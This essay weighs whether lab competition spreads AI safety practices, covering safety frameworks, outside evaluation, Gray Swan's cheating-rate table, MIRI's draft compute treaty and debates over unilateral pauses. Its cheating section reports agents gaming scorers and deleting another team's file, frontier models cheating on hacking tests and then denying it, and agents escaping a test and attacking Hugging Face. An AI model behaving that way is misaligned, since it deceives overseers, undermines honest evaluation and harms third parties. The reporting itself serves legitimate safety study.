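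Habryka's testimony makes it likely that Yudkowsky expected something like this. It can't show how good a forecaster he is, since that would also require counting the predictions he got wrong. The prediction was also about how a company behaves when a promise becomes hard to keep. A person could be right about that and wrong about how hard it is to align a superintelligence, which matters much more to Yudkowsky's case for a halt.

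### What rivals and lawmakers copied

The idea of a safety framework spread to Anthropic's main competitors and then into law. California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), passed in 2025, relies on frontier companies to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence for it, while government bodies check their claims. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi 2026) reports that SB 53 has inspired similar frameworks in New York (the RAISE Act) and Illinois. Karnofsky's 2023 scenario, in which a voluntary practice becomes a legal requirement, has partly come true.

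Only the less burdensome safety practices have become law. California has not yet settled how detailed a company's framework must be, and Karnofsky writes that no regulation has come close to requiring ambitious safeguards or a pause under set conditions. In his experience, policymakers care enormously about whether a measure would slow the industry. He now hopes that companies will adopt more safety practices that don't slow them down, so that governments can later require them. This is a realistic way to spread such practices, but it offers little help in spreading measures that would slow companies down.

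Voluntary adoption can also be slow. Meta published its framework 17 months after Anthropic did. Such a delay does no harm if a practice starts to spread years before anyone needs it, but it is far too long if a careful lab discovers an essential safeguard when its nearest careless rival is three or seven months from a dangerous system.

Outside evaluation has moved faster. In September 2026 Anthropic committed to stronger independent assessment and signed a White House accord in which companies pledged to work with external auditors or evaluators. A month later it began giving a team from METR access similar to an employee's, according to its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). By then OpenAI had published its own principles for assessors. One is that the company should have time to fix what assessors find before they publish, as Constantin reported in *OpenAI sets out what safety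 assessors should test* (2026). How much these assessments reveal will depend on such terms. GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* recommends continuous access, detailed public reports at least every quarter, and a clear procedure for raising the alarm. The White House's involvement also makes it hard to credit competition alone for the spread of outside evaluation.

Moonshot is a harder case for the skeptics, because it is a Chinese company that publishes its weights and had shown little caution before. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reported that British and American government institutes tested Kimi K3 and found that it helped to develop exploits (programs that use security flaws) and carry out attacks. Its safeguards didn't prevent this. Constantin's (2026) *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* reported that Moonshot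 cut hacking data for Kimi K3.1 Pro before releasing the weights. The company also described how it measured and deliberately reduced the model's ability to write working exploits, an account that Maier's (2026) *Kimi K3.1 Pro* called frank and unusual for a model launch.

Moonshot, a company outside Anthropic's usual circle, gave up some capability for safety, but it isn't clear that Anthropic's example influenced the decision. According to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026), Moonshot announced the change amid growing fears of AI-powered cyberattacks. The two institutes had already drawn attention to the earlier model.

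### How often the models cheat

In December 2026 the security company Gray Swan published a comparison of how often AI agents cheat, meaning that they satisfy the scoring system with a shortcut that leaves the job undone or does damage. One agent, asked to free up space in shared file storage, deleted a large file that another team was still using. Cheating is a good test of the race to the top, because customers don't want agents that do this and every developer has a commercial reason to fix it.

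Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* gives each model's cheating rate as an average over 25 scenarios, for 20 models. Gray Swan keeps the test items private so that developers can't train on them. The scenarios cover 11 software environments, and the testers ran each variant five times, according to Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, which also gives most of these results:

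| Model or group | Runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% each |
| Google's Gemini 4 models | 8.0% to 19.5% |
| Anthropic's older Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| Four open-weight models | 16.6% to 44.1% |
| xAI's Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

The estimates are imprecise because there are so few scenarios. The plausible range for Claude Opus 5.5 is 1.2 to 7.8 percent, so small differences near the top mean little, but the gap between 4 and 50 percent is too large to be explained by chance.

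Technical skill doesn't explain the differences in cheating well either. Google trains some of the most capable models in the world, yet its lowest cheating rate was about ten times OpenAI's. Moonshot had just taken the lead among open-weight models, but its model had one of the highest cheating rates, according to InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026). A company can evidently take one safety problem seriously and neglect another.

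The table is a poor guide to which companies are careful overall. Google's models range from 8.0 to 62.8 percent, almost as widely as the whole field, and Anthropic's rate fell from 14.1 to 4.1 percent between two versions of the same model. Google's newest models were among the strongest on a different test, which measured whether hidden instructions in a document can hijack an agent. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that when the UK's AI Security Institute tested five frontier models for cheating on hacking tasks in July, all five cheated and most denied it when asked. Also in July, OpenAI's agents broke out of a test and attacked the AI company Hugging Face while looking for ways to fool the test's automatic scorer. OpenAI may have fixed much of the problem by November, or the 25 scenarios may not provoke it. Gray Swan pays for its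 public tests itself, but it also sells private ones to AI developers.

A single round of results can't show whether the worst companies are catching up. If Google and xAI bring their rates down to a few percent within a year, the race to the top will have worked for this fault, though slowly. For now, the fault is more than ten times as common in some companies' products as in others', even though customers hate it.

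### Whether this supports the stronger claim

The history of frameworks, outside evaluation and Kimi K3.1 Pro contradicts the strong form of the skeptics' third step, that competition stops safety practices from spreading. The evidence better supports a narrower claim, that companies copy easy practices at very different speeds and won't keep a promise if keeping it would make them fall behind their competitors. This still damages the case for a race to the top if preventing a catastrophe takes burdensome measures, since the total risk depends mostly on the developers that adopt them last.

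How much safety work is needed depends on how hard alignment is, and evidence about company behavior can't settle that. If a few months of extra checking are enough, rivals copying only some of a careful leader's safety practices might give it the time it needs. If the work takes years, as Lifland and MIRI expect, no lead of the present size would be long enough.

The RSP episode is also a single, incomplete case. Anthropic withdrew the promise without having reached a threshold that it admitted was dangerous, and Karnofsky still thinks a unilateral pause could be right in some future circumstances, which he has described in a private document. Mowshowitz doubts that Anthropic will pause, but has promised to say publicly that he was wrong if it ever does so for an extended period and to its own serious disadvantage.

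## From "leading is not enough" to "everyone must stop"

Even if the least careful developer decides the outcome, governments might not have to stop everyone. They could instead force every developer to meet the careful lab's standard, or merge the rival projects into one. MIRI rejects both remedies because it thinks nobody, whether at a company or a regulator, knows how to align a superintelligence. A minimum standard helps only if somebody knows what would be enough.

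In May 2024 MIRI published a communications strategy based on this conclusion. MIRI wanted to persuade the major powers to shut down frontier AI development worldwide, and it believed that nothing less would prevent extinction. It expected ordinary politics to fail because legislators form coalitions by trading concessions, and it feared that most laws meant to keep humanity alive would be "ground down into ineffective compromises". So it decided to tell policymakers and the public bluntly that misaligned superintelligence would kill everyone, including their children, because it thought that only people who understood this would pass strong enough laws and enforce them.

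In the meantime, MIRI also made a smaller request, asking governments and labs to install an "off-switch", meaning controls on computing power and working procedures that would let them halt dangerous AI development if they chose to. A government could agree to install the switch without accepting that it would need to use it. MIRI does not want a permanent ban. It thinks never building smarter-than-human AI would be tragic, but that people should first learn how to build it safely.

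One reader, commenting under MIRI's post, put the chance of extinction below 20 percent and thought it premature to shut down a whole field based on informal arguments and analogies. The reader also complained that MIRI rarely makes predictions that people could check before the catastrophe. Another commenter replied that outcomes can be easier to predict than the path to them, as with the climate in 2100. A third said that climate forecasters also predict what will happen in 2040 and 2070, and that MIRI should be able to do something similar.

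MIRI's researchers have since argued for a halt without assuming near-certain doom, on the grounds that even a 10 percent chance of extinction is unacceptable. The reader's estimate doesn't rule out a risk that large, so the disagreement is partly about how much danger AI's benefits can justify. The reader expected those benefits to be very large for people alive today.

### What the draft treaty would restrict

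*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft treaty written for MIRI's governance team. Under the treaty, the United States and China would lead a coalition, open to every other country, that limits the computing power anyone may use to train a model. The limit is measured in FLOP, the total number of arithmetic operations in a training run.

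| Activity | Rule |
|---|---|
| Training with more than 10²⁴ FLOP | Forbidden |
| Training with 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | Needs approval and monitoring |
| Training with less than 10²² FLOP | Free |
| Keeping more than 16 H100 chips, or their equivalent, in one place | Only in monitored facilities |

The upper limit is strict enough that the developer of the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, which took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, would not be allowed to train it again, though people could keep using existing models. Sixteen H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would reach the lower threshold in about a week and the upper one in two years if each performed 10¹⁵ useful operations a second.

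Limits on computing power would not be enough alone, because researchers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less of it. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing power needed falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a legal run of 10²⁴ FLOP could match DeepSeek-R1 after about 15 months. After a little over four years, a run of 10²² FLOP, which nobody would monitor, could do what takes 10²⁴ today. A single discovery can also save much more than an average year of progress does. By the same estimate, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the requirement sevenfold.

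So the treaty would also forbid research that advances toward superintelligence or makes violations harder to detect. The drafters admit that restricting research is normally a bad idea, but they think this ban could be narrow and that states could enforce it, since only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills. Governments would interview these researchers, protect whistleblowers and use their intelligence services. Inspectors would check that medium-sized training runs used only approved methods.

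In point 4 of *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky said that restraint only buys time unless hardware and software progress both stop. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues deals with software more thoroughly than with hardware. Factories could keep making AI chips as long as the coalition tracked them, and data centers could keep running. A country that left the treaty might therefore be able to build a superintelligence quickly. If the coalition decommissioned the chips and the factories, rebuilding them might take that country a decade or more. They chose the milder version as a compromise between safety, political realism and the value of current AI.

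The halt's supporters expect it to last until alignment is solved, which could take decades. It might end once alignment researchers had a years-long record of solving problems and experts agreed that their methods worked. The LessWrong essay *the failed strategy of artificial intelligence doomers* objects that, apart from Yudkowsky's plan to wait for breakthroughs in human intelligence enhancement, supporters of a halt never explain why going slower would produce more care. The treaty's conditions for ending the halt are a partial answer, since they would keep a hasty government from declaring the problem solved. But they don't guarantee that anyone would solve it, and the halt would also slow alignment research if that research needs experiments on stronger models.

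### One country outside the treaty

The skeptics' argument about the least careful developer also applies to their own remedy. In the invented example with five developers, the chance of catastrophe was 42.8 percent. If a treaty stops all of them except one careless developer with a 20 percent risk, the total falls to 20 percent. If nobody has an alignment method, that developer's risk is much higher, and the treaty has only delayed the catastrophe.

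Scher and colleagues accept this reasoning. They estimate that if the United States paused alone, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If China paused too, but the pause was not enforced elsewhere, the next developer might take a couple of years to reach the same point. They see the main threats to a full treaty as countries that refuse to join and secret projects run by countries that have joined.

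The drafters modeled their treaty on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which has 191 parties and probably kept the number of nuclear powers down. But India, Pakistan and Israel never signed it and built nuclear weapons, and North Korea built them after withdrawing. That record is good for a treaty meant to limit a danger, but it would be a failure for the drafters' treaty, which can't allow a single exception. They compare one superintelligence built outside their treaty to a mass thermonuclear exchange.

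They reply that AI chips are easier to control than a careless company's intentions. Training a frontier model takes thousands of specialized, expensive chips that few companies can make. The coalition would track each new chip from the factory and look for existing ones through sales records, electricity use, surprise inspections and whistleblowers. It would refuse to sell chips or chipmaking equipment to countries outside the treaty. A careful lab has no comparable way to stop its rivals, so a treaty with a few holdouts could still be much safer than an open race with a responsible leader.

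If a country that refused to join acquired the chips anyway, members would start with diplomacy and sanctions and could escalate to other ways of disrupting the project. Governments would then do what Yudkowsky wanted a pivotal act to do, without first needing an aligned superintelligence. They would also face his question to Critch about what happens to a country that refuses.

Scher and colleagues don't promise that any of this will work. They write that leaders might have to choose between letting a secret project finish and abandoning the treaty to build a superintelligence themselves. A government in that position would reason much as AI companies do now.

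Critics also worry that tracking researchers and centralizing AI infrastructure would help authoritarian governments. The drafters grant that states could abuse these powers, but think the present course is worse, because if a private company builds an aligned superintelligence, perhaps one to ten people would control the most powerful technology in the world.

The draft also depends on timing. In November 2025 it described its terms as technically sufficient if governments adopted them at once. It warned that the halt had to come before AI could do much of the work of AI research. After that, governments would have to control the use of existing models as well as the training of new ones, which would be far more invasive. A year later, Anthropic had begun to delay the use of its new models in building their successors, so the draft may already need those stricter controls.

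Most people who object to an international slowdown start with politics. In *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, Mowshowitz lists the most common criticisms of a similar proposal from the AI Futures Project, and the first two are that America would never do it and that China would never do it. MIRI agrees that the political will for its draft treaty doesn't exist yet. It suggests beginning with transparency and other trust-building measures, then adding restrictions as support grows. The White House has taken steps toward a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, which would fit that first stage but falls far short of joint limits on training.

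### Whether a careful lab should stop alone

A treaty could take years to negotiate, if it ever comes. In the autumn of 2026, people who wanted a global pause argued about what a careful lab should do in the meantime.

On October 31 Alexander gave the name SURA ("Stop Unilaterally + Raise Awareness") to the view that careful companies and countries must stop even if their rivals don't, and that employees should quit, including those who work on alignment. He divides the alternatives into Plan A, a global pause that he hopes would last decades, and Plan C, for a world where the race continues. Under Plan C, careful companies get as far ahead as they can, then pause together just before superintelligence and use their joint lead to do alignment research.

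Alexander calls Plan C dangerous but can't think of a better plan for a world without a global pause. According to him, people concerned about AI safety mostly prepared for it until about 2023, when ChatGPT alerted the public and a global pause began to look more likely. He now thinks they have gone too far the other way. In his view, many would give up the fallback even if doing so raised the chance of a pause only slightly or not at all.

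Mowshowitz (2026), in *Scott Alexander's Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, starts from the opposite presumption, that people helping to build something that might kill everyone should stop and tell others to stop unless they have an extremely good reason to continue. He concedes Alexander's best point, that Plan A will probably fail and that many of the futures in which humanity survives involve Plan C. But he expects reasonable forms of SURA to help on balance even then, because employees who resign and sound the alarm change what the public and politicians believe, and those who stay and improve capabilities use up the time left for alignment.

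They therefore disagree about what a careful lab's withdrawal would do if the race went on. Alexander thinks it would leave the world to less careful companies. Mowshowitz thinks it could also slow the race and strengthen the case for ending it, though he isn't sure every form of withdrawal would do more good than harm. He also thinks the practical difference between their positions is smaller than it looks.

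In *Three Points About AI Safety*, the economics blogger Decker (2026) sides with Alexander for a different reason. Decker sees no realistic way for AI to kill everyone within the next three years, and thinks companies need a lead and some market power to take precautions. If the leaders paused now, the trailing companies would catch up and everyone would take more risks. This assumes that a company will use its lead for safety when needed, which the skeptics doubt. Mechanize, an AI company, sponsored the post, though Decker says this did not influence the views in it.

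Geoffrey Irving, an alignment researcher, objects in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* (2026) that Alexander attacked the weakest kind of unilateral pause. Irving proposes that a frontier lab stop capabilities research, move the staff to alignment and products, and invite others to follow. If nobody does, it starts training again. The lab can define the pause itself to fit its existing teams, which is much easier than agreeing on a definition with competitors.

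Irving and Alexander disagree about whether a company that stops first gives up the race. A company with a three-month lead could pause for one month, which might bring about a wider pause. If nobody followed, it would still have two months for Plan C. A company only a few weeks ahead could lose first place by pausing that long.

Irving doubts that a company would agree more readily to pause if the pause were conditional on its rivals pausing too. An ordinary pause requires only a decision by the company's own management. A conditional one also requires the company to judge from ambiguous evidence whether its rivals have really committed themselves, and companies seldom act on such evidence.

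Vitalik Buterin (2026), a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, objects to the fallback on moral grounds in *Contra Scott on SURA*. He argues that Plan C is functionally the same as openly nationalistic calls to win the AI race, because in both cases people who believe they are the good guys conclude that they should accelerate. He appeals to a principle from Alexander's own older essays, that people should prefer methods that work better for those who are right. Logical debate is one such method because true claims are easier to defend, while violence works equally well for anybody. Buterin compares Plan C to violence because any developer can decide that it is the careful one. Elon Musk, for example, has indicated that he joined the race because it would happen even without him.

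Alexander replied that a mutual pause was his first choice and a pause among the careful companies his second. He accepted that the companies might fail to arrange even that, but denied that the better side should then surrender. He opposes war but wouldn't ask Ukrainians to desert their army. He would like every country to give up nuclear weapons but wouldn't ask one to do it while its enemies kept theirs.

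*Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race* (Pace, 2026) quotes this reply and offers other comparisons. In one, drug cartels are arming to overthrow the Mexican government, and a group of citizens arms itself to do so first, promising to arrest the cartels and restore democracy afterward. Pace asks whether a government that had stopped the cartels should then reward the citizens or arrest them too. In another, an AI safety company starts building a doomsday device because its staff are more upstanding than a competitor's.

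Ukraine can win its war without destroying the world, but a doomsday device can destroy the world even if it is run well. Alexander's comparisons fit if a careful lab has a fair chance of building a harmless superintelligence, while Pace's fit if the careful lab's product would be about as deadly as its rival's. Which is true depends on whether anyone can find a working alignment method in the time that a lead provides, and the analogies can't settle that.

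### Amodei's middle course

Employees of AI companies feel the pressure too. In July 2026 more than 1,100 of them asked the US government, in an open letter titled *Pacing the Frontier*, to support an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. They asked the government rather than their employers, which suggests that many of them didn't think one company could slow down alone. The letter is weaker evidence for MIRI's position that everyone must stop, because people can want the means to slow AI without wanting to stop it.

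Amodei had reached a similar view by September. His first essay gave two reasons for slowing down: the attack by OpenAI's agents, and AI's drastically faster progress since about the summer. He proposed putting outside evaluators inside the companies, having democratic governments and industry jointly control the pace, and talking with China about safety while the United States kept its limits on chip exports. Karpf (2026) reported in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Altman and Musk responded favorably. Karpf agreed that commercial competition makes the risks worse but asked why the industry should be trusted to regulate itself, especially when Amodei's company was winning the race and preparing to go public.

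In his November essay, Amodei gave Congress a larger role. He proposed a law that would require risk assessments, independent testing and embedded evaluators, and would let the government block dangerous training. It would also impose a "speed limit", a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much more capable model could help build the next one. The limit is meant to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which each generation of AI designs its successor too quickly for people to check the work.

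Without waiting for the law, Anthropic introduced its own 14-day waiting period, which could grow longer over time, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). It also moved more than 100 employees to safety work, according to *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026). And it delayed the start of training on its next model by at least six weeks to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei calling the delay "very substantial" because American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

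The delay is evidence against the claim that a company under competition will never choose to slow down. It may have used up much of Anthropic's lead, and Amodei says no security incident forced it. But it is small compared with what the skeptics want, since even four 14-day waits a year would total only eight weeks. Anthropic also chose the length of both delays, and after it dropped its earlier commitment to pause, critics have reason to ask what would keep the delays in place if a rival pulled ahead.

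Amodei rejects a general pause because he expects great benefits from AI, doesn't want authoritarian states to build it first, and believes companies can build it safely. If Anthropic stopped believing that, he writes, "we would stop". Mowshowitz complains that Amodei asserts this optimism more than he argues for it. MIRI would say the condition for stopping has already been met.

Lifland and his colleagues at the AI Futures Project still want years of slowdown under an agreement with China, and they suggest MIRI's treaty as one of two models for it. They doubt that researchers, even with AI's help, are within a year or two of knowing with high confidence how to align a superintelligence. Amodei himself estimates that the American lead over China is rarely more than 6 to 12 months.

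Lifland's group wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible, to gain time and show China that it is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate. The United States would resume only if the talks failed and China seemed determined to race. It would then go as slowly as it could without losing, while trying to slow China down. This is close to Irving's conditional pause, but for a country instead of a company. It also leaves room for the kind of fallback that Alexander wants to keep, since a government that resumed work would have to use whatever lead it still had.
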